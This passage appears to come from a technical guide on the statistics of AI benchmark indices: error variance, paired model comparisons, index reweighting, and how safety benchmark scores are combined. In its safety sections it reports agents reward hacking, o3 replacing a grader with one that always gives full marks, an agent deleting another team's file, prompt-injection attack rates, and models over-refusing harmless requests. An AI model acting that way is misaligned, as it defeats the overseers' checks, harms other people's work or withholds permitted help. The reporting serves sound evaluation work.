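Adding the variances also assumes that errors in different components are uncorrelated. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) measures the effect of this assumption on a composite of two scores for a statistical model. The errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.31, and treating them as independent made the composite's 95% interval 11% too narrow. In a second example, with a correlation of 0.71, the interval was 24% too narrow.

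In the Intelligence Index, the two Terminal-Bench evaluations run models through the same agent software, which may suit some models better than others. If this gave the two evaluations' errors a correlation of 0.3, the index's standard error would rise from 1.53 to 1.64 points.

### What published intervals cover

Artificial Analysis's methodology gives no confidence interval for the index, but it does describe 95% intervals for the Elo ratings on two separate evaluations: GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks and was part of the index until October, and Code2Video-AA, which tests the design of short videos. The Code2Video-AA intervals reflect which pairs of videos the judge happened to compare. They do not cover the choice of design briefs or the chance that a model would produce a better video on another attempt. A narrow interval therefore means only that more comparisons of the same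 videos would give a similar rating.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) introduces a 37-question reasoning benchmark for people and AI models. Its results show how much an interval's width depends on which errors it includes. Run-to-run variation had a standard deviation of 0.08 on the benchmark's scoring scale, while the total error for a single run was 0.17. This implies an error of 0.15 from the choice of questions, so averaging five runs would lower the total only to about 0.15.

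The paper also compares the models with a sample of people:

| Sources of error in the 95% interval | GPT-5 (98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (53rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs only | 96th to 98th | 45th to 61st |
| Runs, questions and people | 86th to 100th | 0 to 91st |

Based on the second row, GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from the bottom of the human range to near the top. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that it was close to the average person.

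### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most people use an index to compare models, and part of the question-sampling error cancels when both models answer the same questions. A paired calculation takes this into account:

1. For each question, average each model's results over its runs and subtract one model's average from the other's.
2. Within each evaluation, find the variance of these differences and divide it by the number of questions.
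3. Multiply by *w*², add up the evaluations and take the square root.

For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions once. Both solve 45, only A solves 15, only B solves 5, and neither solves 35. A leads by 60% to 50%:

- If someone treats the scores as independent, the error variance of the difference is (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 100 = 0.0049, and the standard error is 7.0 percentage points.
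- In the paired calculation, the difference is +1 on 15 questions, −1 on 5 and 0 on 80. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0019, and the standard error is 4.4 points.

On the same data, A's lead is 1.4 times the unpaired standard error but 2.3 times the paired one, so it is significant at the usual 95% level only under the paired calculation.

For the whole index, the benefit depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate from question to question. The following figures use the total variance of 2.35 and apply the same correlation to every evaluation:

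| Correlation between the models' results | Standard error of the difference (index points) | Lead needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to solve the same questions. Pairing results by question therefore reduces error most for close competitors, the models people most often want to compare.

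Rerun error then matters more because it does not cancel. With the run variances used above and chances of success that correlate at 0.9 across questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.93 points, and reruns account for about two thirds of the error variance.

The paired calculation requires results for individual questions. Several of the evaluations keep their questions or answers private so that developers cannot train models on them. Artificial Analysis is therefore best placed to publish paired intervals, at least for the few models at the top.

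### The error compared with the gaps

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis published scores for 12 models on version 4.3 of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 51, Claude Fable 5 at 50, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47. The other six scored between 26 and 44.

Applying version 5.0.1's error to these scores gives only a rough comparison because that version has different components. If two models' results correlate at 0.5, a 2-point lead over the third-placed model is well within the error. That lead would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.78. A 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about four standard errors, and a 9-point lead over the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is about six. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a reported 2-point lead could be anywhere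 between 1 and 3 points.

The index's reliability again depends on which models are in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the error variance is common to all the models and drops out of the ranking, leaving 1.17:

| Models | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability for ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Top six | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| Top four | 1.5 | 0.48 |

About half of the variation among the top four scores would therefore be error, though four scores are far too few to estimate reliability precisely.

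### How the index changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis revised the category weights three times between January and October:

| Version | Month | Agents, later knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 | October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

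The first and last rows have the same weights but describe very different indices. Every current component entered in September or October, although four are new versions of older tests. The categories also changed. For instance, Humanity's Last Exam counted towards science until October, but its successor, HLE-Diamond, counts towards the general category.

One reason for the changes was saturation. In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, an instruction-following test, because its scores no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September, it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also doubled the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index. Version 4.3 raised that share to 45%.

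The new components are harder, but several are short. The error variance for version 5.0.1, excluding AA-Briefcase, is 2.35. The same calculation for version 4.3 gives at most about 1.8, even if SciCode, a scientific programming test in that version, had only 40 independent questions. The increase comes mainly from FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together have 30% of the weight and 202 tasks.

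A larger error can be worth accepting if the new tasks also spread the models further apart. For example, when the second version of CritPt came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, and the index now uses only the other 40. Suppose two models both solve all 30 easy problems, and one solves four more of the hard ones than the other. Its lead is 5.7 percentage points on the full set and 10 points on the hard subset. At a weight of 10%, using the hard subset adds 1.0 point to the gap in the index instead of 0.6.

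Any error in the number of hard problems solved grows by the same factor, so the ratio of lead to error within CritPt hardly changes. But among the leading models, the test now counts as if Artificial Analysis had raised its weight from 10% to 17.5%.

Choosing problems by the results of particular models can also introduce bias. If one of the seven models failed a fairly easy problem once by chance, that problem stayed in the test. Later models may gain a small advantage because their own chance failures played no part in the selection. Artificial Analysis recognises a similar problem in the original Humanity's Last Exam, which used several older models to help select difficult questions, and discourages direct comparisons between those models and others.

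Revisions also make progress hard to track. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 in September on version 4.3, which was harder, so the drop does not show that the model got worse. A chart that joins scores from two versions needs results for the same models on both.

### Which models gain from other weights

The effect of new weights on the gap between two groups of models is easy to calculate when category scores are available:

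change in gap = sum of (change in weight × gap in the category)

Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by 15 points in science and 5 in knowledge work. Moving 10% of the total weight from science to knowledge work would narrow the overall gap by 0.10 × (15 − 5), or 1 point. If they trailed by the same amount in every category, changing the category weights would not affect the overall gap.

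Raschka's scores for Mistral Large 4 show how much the choice of weights can change a single model's score. Its four category scores average 26.0 with equal weights. With September's weights it would score 28.1, because it does best in knowledge work and the general category. With 30% each for science and coding and 20% each for the others, it would score 24.0. A model scoring 26 in every category would tie with it under equal weights, trail it by about 2 points under September's weights and lead it by 2 under the weights that favor science and coding. Those shifts are larger than the standard error of Mistral Large 4's score. Raschka warns against using the category scores to reconstruct official totals, partly because Artificial Analysis fixes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index.

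A change to one component can also favour one developer over another. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a GDP.pdf score of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. GDP.pdf then had a weight of 10%, so this difference gave GPT-6 Astra an advantage of 0.70 index points. Version 5.0 halved the weight, which reduced the advantage to 0.35 points. The two models had tied on version 4.3, so the change could decide which one appears first. However, the 7-point lead on GDP.pdf is uncertain, with an unpaired standard error of about 6 points.

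For open-weight models, there is some evidence from models that appeared in more than one version. Artificial Analysis compared Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Fable 5 in July, and Willison (2026) gave August scores for several open-weight models on a technology blog. The table combines these with the June, August and September announcements:

| Leading model and competitor | Competitor's type | Earlier gap | Gap in version 4.3 |
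|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Within 1 point (July) | 3 points |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Within 3 (July) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Open-weight | 10 (August) | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open-weight | 18 (June) | 24 |

All three open-weight models fell 3 to 6 points further behind. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, also fell further behind, so at least part of the change may have come from harder tests that widened the gaps between all models. The index also added new evaluations and graders between these versions, and readers cannot separate their effects from those of the index's new weights using the published totals. Artificial Analysis could separate them by recalculating the same models' scores with one change at a time.

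Comparing the best model of each type in different months is even less useful. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 16 points in June and 9 points in September. Both the models and the index had changed in between, so the smaller gap does not show that the new version favored open-weight models more than the old one did. For models in both versions, the gaps widened.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

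Like the curves that Lin and Lin fitted, the Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI bases the index on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) that estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

The method applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In the two-parameter form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

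expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

As before, *θ* is the model's ability, but *b* is now the difficulty of a whole benchmark and *a* is its discrimination, or slope. The method links benchmarks through the models that have results on several of them. If the same models score much lower on one benchmark than on another, the method estimates that the first is harder.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 80% on the easy benchmark has an estimated ability of 1.39. A model that scores 50% on the hard one has an estimated ability of 2, so it ranks higher despite its lower published score. The formula predicts that this second model would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

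The abilities have no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes the scale with two models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the estimated difference between those two models. Ratios of scores are not meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

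Because the abilities are on one scale, new benchmarks can replace saturated ones while scores stay comparable over time. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although their method did not use release dates. Such a trend is harder to see in an index like Artificial Analysis's, whose scores fall whenever the tests become harder. Linking old and new benchmarks still depends on having enough models with results on both, and on the curve describing those results well.

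#### Implicit weights

Nobody chooses the weight of each benchmark in this kind of index, but the fitting method implies weights. If it minimises squared errors and the benchmark parameters are known, the best estimate of a model's ability is the one at which:

sum of *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (actual score − *p*) = 0

Here *p* is the model's expected score. A benchmark has the most weight when its slope is steep and the model's expected score is about 50%. At the same slope, it has only 19% as much weight if the expected score is 95%, and 4% if it is 99%. Saturated benchmarks therefore carry little weight for the best models, even if no one removes them. If the fitting method maximises likelihood instead, as in the item response models described earlier, the *p* × (1 − *p*) term disappears and the weight depends only on the slope.

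With squared errors, the weights also differ between models. A strong model's estimate depends mostly on hard benchmarks, and a weak model's depends mostly on easier ones. This is appropriate if all the benchmarks measure a single ability, but questionable if the hard ones mainly test mathematics and the easy ones mainly test factual knowledge. The two models' scores would then measure different mixes of skills, though they appear to be on the same scale.

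Neither version of the condition includes the number of questions. Unless the modeller adds a term for it, a 40-question benchmark counts as much as a 3,000-question benchmark with the same slope and expected score. Near-duplicate benchmarks also count separately, which the similarity-based weights of Lin and Lin address. Because the method assumes one underlying ability, a model that is unusually good at a few skills may get a middling score that describes none of its skills well.

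#### Intervals and comparisons

Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval with each model's score. If such an interval is calculated by resampling benchmarks, it shows how much the score depends on which benchmarks the model was tested on. Resampling questions within each benchmark instead shows the error from the choice of questions. Other things being equal, a model with results on five similar benchmarks should have an interval about twice as wide as one with results on 20.

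The bounds matter for claims about which model leads. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. When two models' intervals overlap substantially, both the date one overtook the other and the length of the lead are uncertain. This uncertainty affects the difference between a year and three months much less than it would affect a difference of a few weeks.

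Vyas, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, uses the intervals to set weights in a larger composite. Vyas treats them as 90% intervals and gives the Epoch index this weight for each model:

weight = 30% × (1 − width of the model's interval ÷ range of all models' scores)

If the scores range over 20 points, the Epoch index gets a weight of 27% for a model with an interval 2 points wide and 21% for one with an interval 6 points wide. Because the weights differ between models, a model that does badly on the Epoch index could get a higher composite score just because its result there is less certain. It would be better to use the same weights for every model and report a wider interval for the uncertain one.

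A second index is also a useful check on conclusions that depend on a capability score. *Frontier Lag* repeated its analysis with the Artificial Analysis index in place of Epoch's and found effects in the same direction for its first two hypotheses. The substitute was available for only 55% of the 18,574 papers in the audit. The agreement supports the direction of those two results but does not mean that both indices would rank closely matched models in the same order.

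## AI safety scores: what an average can and cannot say

Scores on AI capability benchmarks mostly rise together, so an average means roughly the same thing after moderate changes in the weights. On safety benchmarks, one score can rise as another falls. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a score that combines both results may reward caution more than good judgement. An average can also hide rare failures, which safety tests are often run to find.

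### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, which had between 200 and 1,318 questions each after it removed those that could not separate the models. It estimated every model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to see how many underlying abilities could account for the differences. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

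| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor predictor of which group it falls into. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither falls into the same group as the other refusal tests. Truthfulness has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), and models that do well on AHB tend to do worse on TruthfulQA (correlation −0.56).

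The third factor is the least certain. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, so part of their 0.58 correlation could come from the scoring method. The paper's only firm conclusion is that there are at least two abilities.

An unweighted average of such a set depends on how many tests of each kind happen to exist. Five of the eight benchmarks give credit for refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is devoted to answering harmless ones. On an average of these six, a model that refused every request would score 83%, while a model that refused 85% of the harmful requests and answered 70% of the harmless ones would score 82.5%. If the questions were pooled instead, the first model would score 67% and the second 80%, because OR-Bench-Hard is the longest benchmark and supplies a third of the questions.

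### A benchmark that points the other way

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests only look harmful, are between −0.67 and −0.77. The effect on a composite of the three follows from the variances:

- The correlations of 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67 add up to −0.55, an average of −0.18.
- The sum of the three standardised scores has a variance of 3 + 2 × (−0.55) = 1.90.
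- Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raises the score, makes all three correlations positive. They add up to 2.33, an average of 0.78.
- The variance of the sum is then 3 + 2 × 2.33 = 7.66.

If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.95, the error variance is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 both before and after the reversal. The composite's reliability is therefore 1 − 0.15/1.90 = 0.92 before the reversal and 0.98 after it.

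*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar effect in practice. The researchers tried to recover the models' ranking on the full composite from 25 questions per model, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 questions picked at random, the reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their methods for picking better questions achieved.

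The reversed composite is easy to measure because it measures strictness. A model that refused every request would score highest, so the composite is not a safety score in any ordinary sense. The original sum isn't much better. Its correlation with the reversed composite is 0.73, so it also measures mostly strictness, and models that answer more harmless requests tend to score slightly lower on it.

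Doubling the weight of OR-Bench-Hard sets the two goals against each other on nearly equal terms:

| Composite | Variance | Reliability | Correlation with strictness (the reversed composite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, original scores | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Equal weights, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 7.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Double weight on OR-Bench-Hard, original scores | 2.02 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

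The last composite is the least reliable and probably the most useful. Most of the differences in strictness cancel out, so it mainly measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Models differ less in this, so the same benchmarks measure it with more relative error. A builder who wants to measure this should raise the reliability by adding questions, not by reversing a component, which would change what the composite measures. Doubling the length of all three benchmarks would raise the reliability from 0.85 to 0.92.

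### Joining opposed goals on purpose

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that deliberately combines opposed goals. It uses five evaluations and two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. The index is a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Without the second rate, according to the announcement, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

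How much protection the second rate gives depends on the type of mean as well as the weights. Suppose refusals have a weight of two thirds. These models are invented:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 83 | 80 |
| B | 80% | 90% | 83 | 83 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 0 |

A model that refuses every request still gets two thirds of the points with the arithmetic mean. The weighted harmonic mean, 1 ÷ (⅔ ÷ refusal rate + ⅓ ÷ answer rate), drops to zero when either rate does. It also separates A from B, which tie on the arithmetic mean. Neither mean is correct for every use. A company that wants a model to screen dangerous chemistry questions may prefer A, and one that runs a medical helpline may prefer B.

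Open and closed models are also harder to compare on this index because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker would face, but part of a gap in scores between the two types may come from the filters around closed models rather than the models themselves.

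The alternative is to report the rates separately. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart, ranks models by how much harmful content they produce, and prints the rate of unnecessary refusals in brackets. Unnecessary refusals have zero weight in the ranking, so an over-cautious model can still come first. But readers can see how often each model refuses harmless prompts and apply their own weights.

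### Worst categories and pass marks

The builder of a composite score can report the model's lowest category score, or set a pass mark that the model has to reach in every category, so that good results in one category of harm can't make up for bad results in another.

The lowest category score tends to understate a model's true pass rate in that category, because the category came last partly by chance. Suppose a test has five categories of 200 prompts each, and a model's true pass rate is 98% in all of them. The expected lowest score is about 96.8%. With the same 1,000 prompts divided into 20 categories of 50, the same model's expected lowest score is 93.6%. Lowest scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same categories and lengths. The lowest score is also noisier than the average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in the five-category test, compared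 with 0.4 for the average.

Even so, the lowest score can reveal a problem that an average cannot:

| True pass rates | Average | Expected lowest score | Chance of reaching 95% in every category | Chance of reaching 97% in every category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% in all five categories | 98% | 96.8% | 99% | 56% |
| 100% in four categories, 90% in one | 98% | 90% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

A pass mark of 95% separates the two models almost perfectly. A mark of 97% fails the first model nearly half the time, even though its true pass rate is above 97% in every category. A builder who wants a true pass rate of 97% can set the mark slightly lower to allow for error, or test each category with more prompts. With 800 prompts per category, the first model's expected lowest category score is 97.4%.

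Some published assessments follow rules of this kind. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards. It also sets a floor, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. The floor is therefore hard to dismiss as impractical, but it may be too low if current practice is poor.

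*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses five risks separately: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. The framework sorts results into green, yellow and red zones. A red result on any one risk calls for suspending development or deployment until the developer has reduced that risk, even if the results on the other four are green.

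A pass mark discards information. A model that barely passes gets the same result as one that passes easily, and a tiny change in score near the mark can reverse a decision. An average is still useful for choosing between two models that have both passed.

### Rare failures and few scenarios

When failures are rare, the number of different situations in a test limits what anyone can conclude from it. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache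 deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest (62.8%). Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports.

With 25 scenarios, each accounts for 4 percentage points of the average. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The risks are very different, because a user could avoid the one situation where the first model cheats but would have to check all of the second model's work.

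The standard error also depends on how the failures cluster. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra did all of its cheating in one scenario, in a fifth of the runs there:

- The average is 20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%.
- The standard deviation across scenarios is 4 percentage points.
- The standard error is 4 ÷ √25 = 0.8 points, as large as the rate itself.

If someone redrew 25 scenarios at random from these 25, with replacement, the one scenario in which the model cheated would be missing 36% of the time, and the model would score 0%. Repeating the existing scenarios would not reduce this uncertainty. Even a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios, at the 95% confidence level.

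This problem is too small to explain large gaps between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%, so one or two unlucky choices cannot explain the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its 12-point gap with Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%, is less certain. The standard error of that difference would be about 14 points if each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario and their results were independent.

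A low cheating rate matters more when an agent has many chances to cheat. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. With 100 independent chances, an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% has a 98% chance. On a scale from 0 to 100, these agents would score 99.2 and 95.9, so both results would look good and the difference between them would look small.

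Rates also need to be in the same unit before they are averaged. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts on the tracker's benchmark for prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. On chemical misuse, Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7%, but for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, 5.7% per attempt would be 59% over 15, and 2.3% over 15 would be less than 0.2% per attempt. This conversion is only rough because real attackers learn from their failures. Averaging the two published figures would still treat them as about equally serious.

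Public competitions can supply the large samples that a fixed set of scenarios lacks. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, or roughly 200,000 per model. With that many attempts, luck in individual attempts hardly affects even the lowest break rate, 0.3%. However, the attempts are far from independent. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, so the results still depend on who took part and which methods they shared.

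The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. This result is compatible with very low rates of cheating. A model that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 independent opportunities. Knowing whether a model has ever cheated therefore becomes less informative as testing gets more thorough, because the answer will nearly always be yes.

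### Failures in one language or category

A weighted average can almost hide a failure that is concentrated in a small part of a benchmark. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's harmful prompts are in English and 5% are in another language. A model refuses 99% of the English prompts and 60% of the others. Its overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60, or about 97%. A second model that refuses 97% in both languages gets about the same score. If the builder weights the languages equally, the first model's score falls to 79.5% and the second's stays at 97%.

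Weighting by the number of prompts makes sense if the benchmark reflects how people use the model and the only question is how often it fails overall. It makes much less sense for attacks, because an attacker can choose the model's weakest language. A builder should at least publish the rate for each language. Rates based on few prompts will be imprecise, but if the 5% amounts to 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 60% has a standard error of 7 points, which is small enough to reveal a gap of 39 points.

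A low average rate of cheating on software tasks can conceal serious incidents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across a large set of tasks. On one programming problem, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always gave a perfect score. METR lists the tasks on which o3 cheated, and that list is more useful than the average to anyone planning to use the model for similar work.

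An average can also hide a weakness in a model's confidence. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) gave eight models five tasks on how well they judge their own answers and other people's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one task (88), because its confidence tended to be higher when it was right, and the worst score on another (41). In the second task, it answered 12 factual questions and stated a confidence of 100 on eleven and 95 on the other, but four answers were marked wrong, one of them only because it included a middle initial.

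Flash's average over the five tasks was 70.6, the fifth highest of the eight models. A company that sends answers to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence drops below 80 would have caught none of Flash's mistakes on those 12 questions. Penalties for unvarying confidence account for part of the low score, but without them the score would still be only 60, compared with 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

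### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score for ten open models and test it with other weights. They use "reliability" to mean how far people can depend on a model's answers. The score averages three components on a scale from 0 to 1: calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), robustness (how much accuracy survives typos and rewording) and uncertainty (how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones). They consider a model suitable for use with minimal supervision if it scores 0.8 or more, and unsuitable where safety is critical if it scores below 0.6.

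As a check, Salla and colleagues gave calibration half of the weight, then gave robustness half of it. They report that the order of the top three and bottom three models did not change. The published components allow a recalculation:

| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Uncertainty | Published score | Mean of the components | With half the weight on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
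| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Most of the ranking could not have changed in this check. Mistral-8x22B is best on all three components, and the bottom three models are in the same order on all three, so no positive weights could move them. The order of Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 could have changed. With half the weight on calibration, the rounded components put DeepSeek R1 ahead by 0.783 to 0.780, but a gap that small could be due to rounding.

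The models' categories change more easily than their ranking. Mistral-8x22B is the only model in the top category, and it drops out when robustness has half the weight. The three lowest published scores also differ from the mean of their components by up to 0.21. Using the mean would move Mistral-7B from the middle category to the bottom one.

The calibration figures have a problem too. Each score is 1 minus the model's calibration error divided by the worst model's error, which is 0.062. Mistral-8x22B has an error of 0.031, or 0.025 after correction, so the formula gives 0.50 or 0.60 instead of the published 0.91. Either score would put the model's total at about 0.7. Trying other weights cannot reveal this kind of error, because every version uses the same component scores.

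### Alpha from eight models

Oliveira reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56 across the five task scores of the *Metacognitive Probe*, and recalculating it from the published table gives the same value. The five task variances add up to 454 and the variance of the total is 817, so alpha is 5/4 × (1 − 454/817) = 0.56.

With only eight models, an alpha of 0.56 is close to uninformative. If scores follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Even if the estimate were precise, it might mean only that the tasks measure different things. They are meant to, which is why Oliveira calls the figure "moderate but not validating". Some of the models gave identical outputs on repeated runs, but this rules out only error from variation between runs.

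The same table supports a more useful calculation, of how much each task counts:

| Task | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence to accuracy within a task | 20% | 0.3% |
| Spotting errors and doubtful sources | 20% | 12% |
| Knowing what it can answer | 20% | 16% |
| Varying confidence with difficulty | 20% | 41% |
| Finding flaws in a chain of reasoning | 20% | 30% |

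Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on a task with almost no effective weight, because scores on it vary little and barely correlate with the total, and last on the task with the most effective weight. Which model leads also depends on the tasks included. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 81.4 to 81.0 on all five tasks, but Sonnet leads by 82.0 to 80.8 once Oliveira leaves out the third task, whose new questions had not yet been piloted. Oliveira treats the two models as indistinguishable and bases the paper's main finding on Flash's separate task scores.
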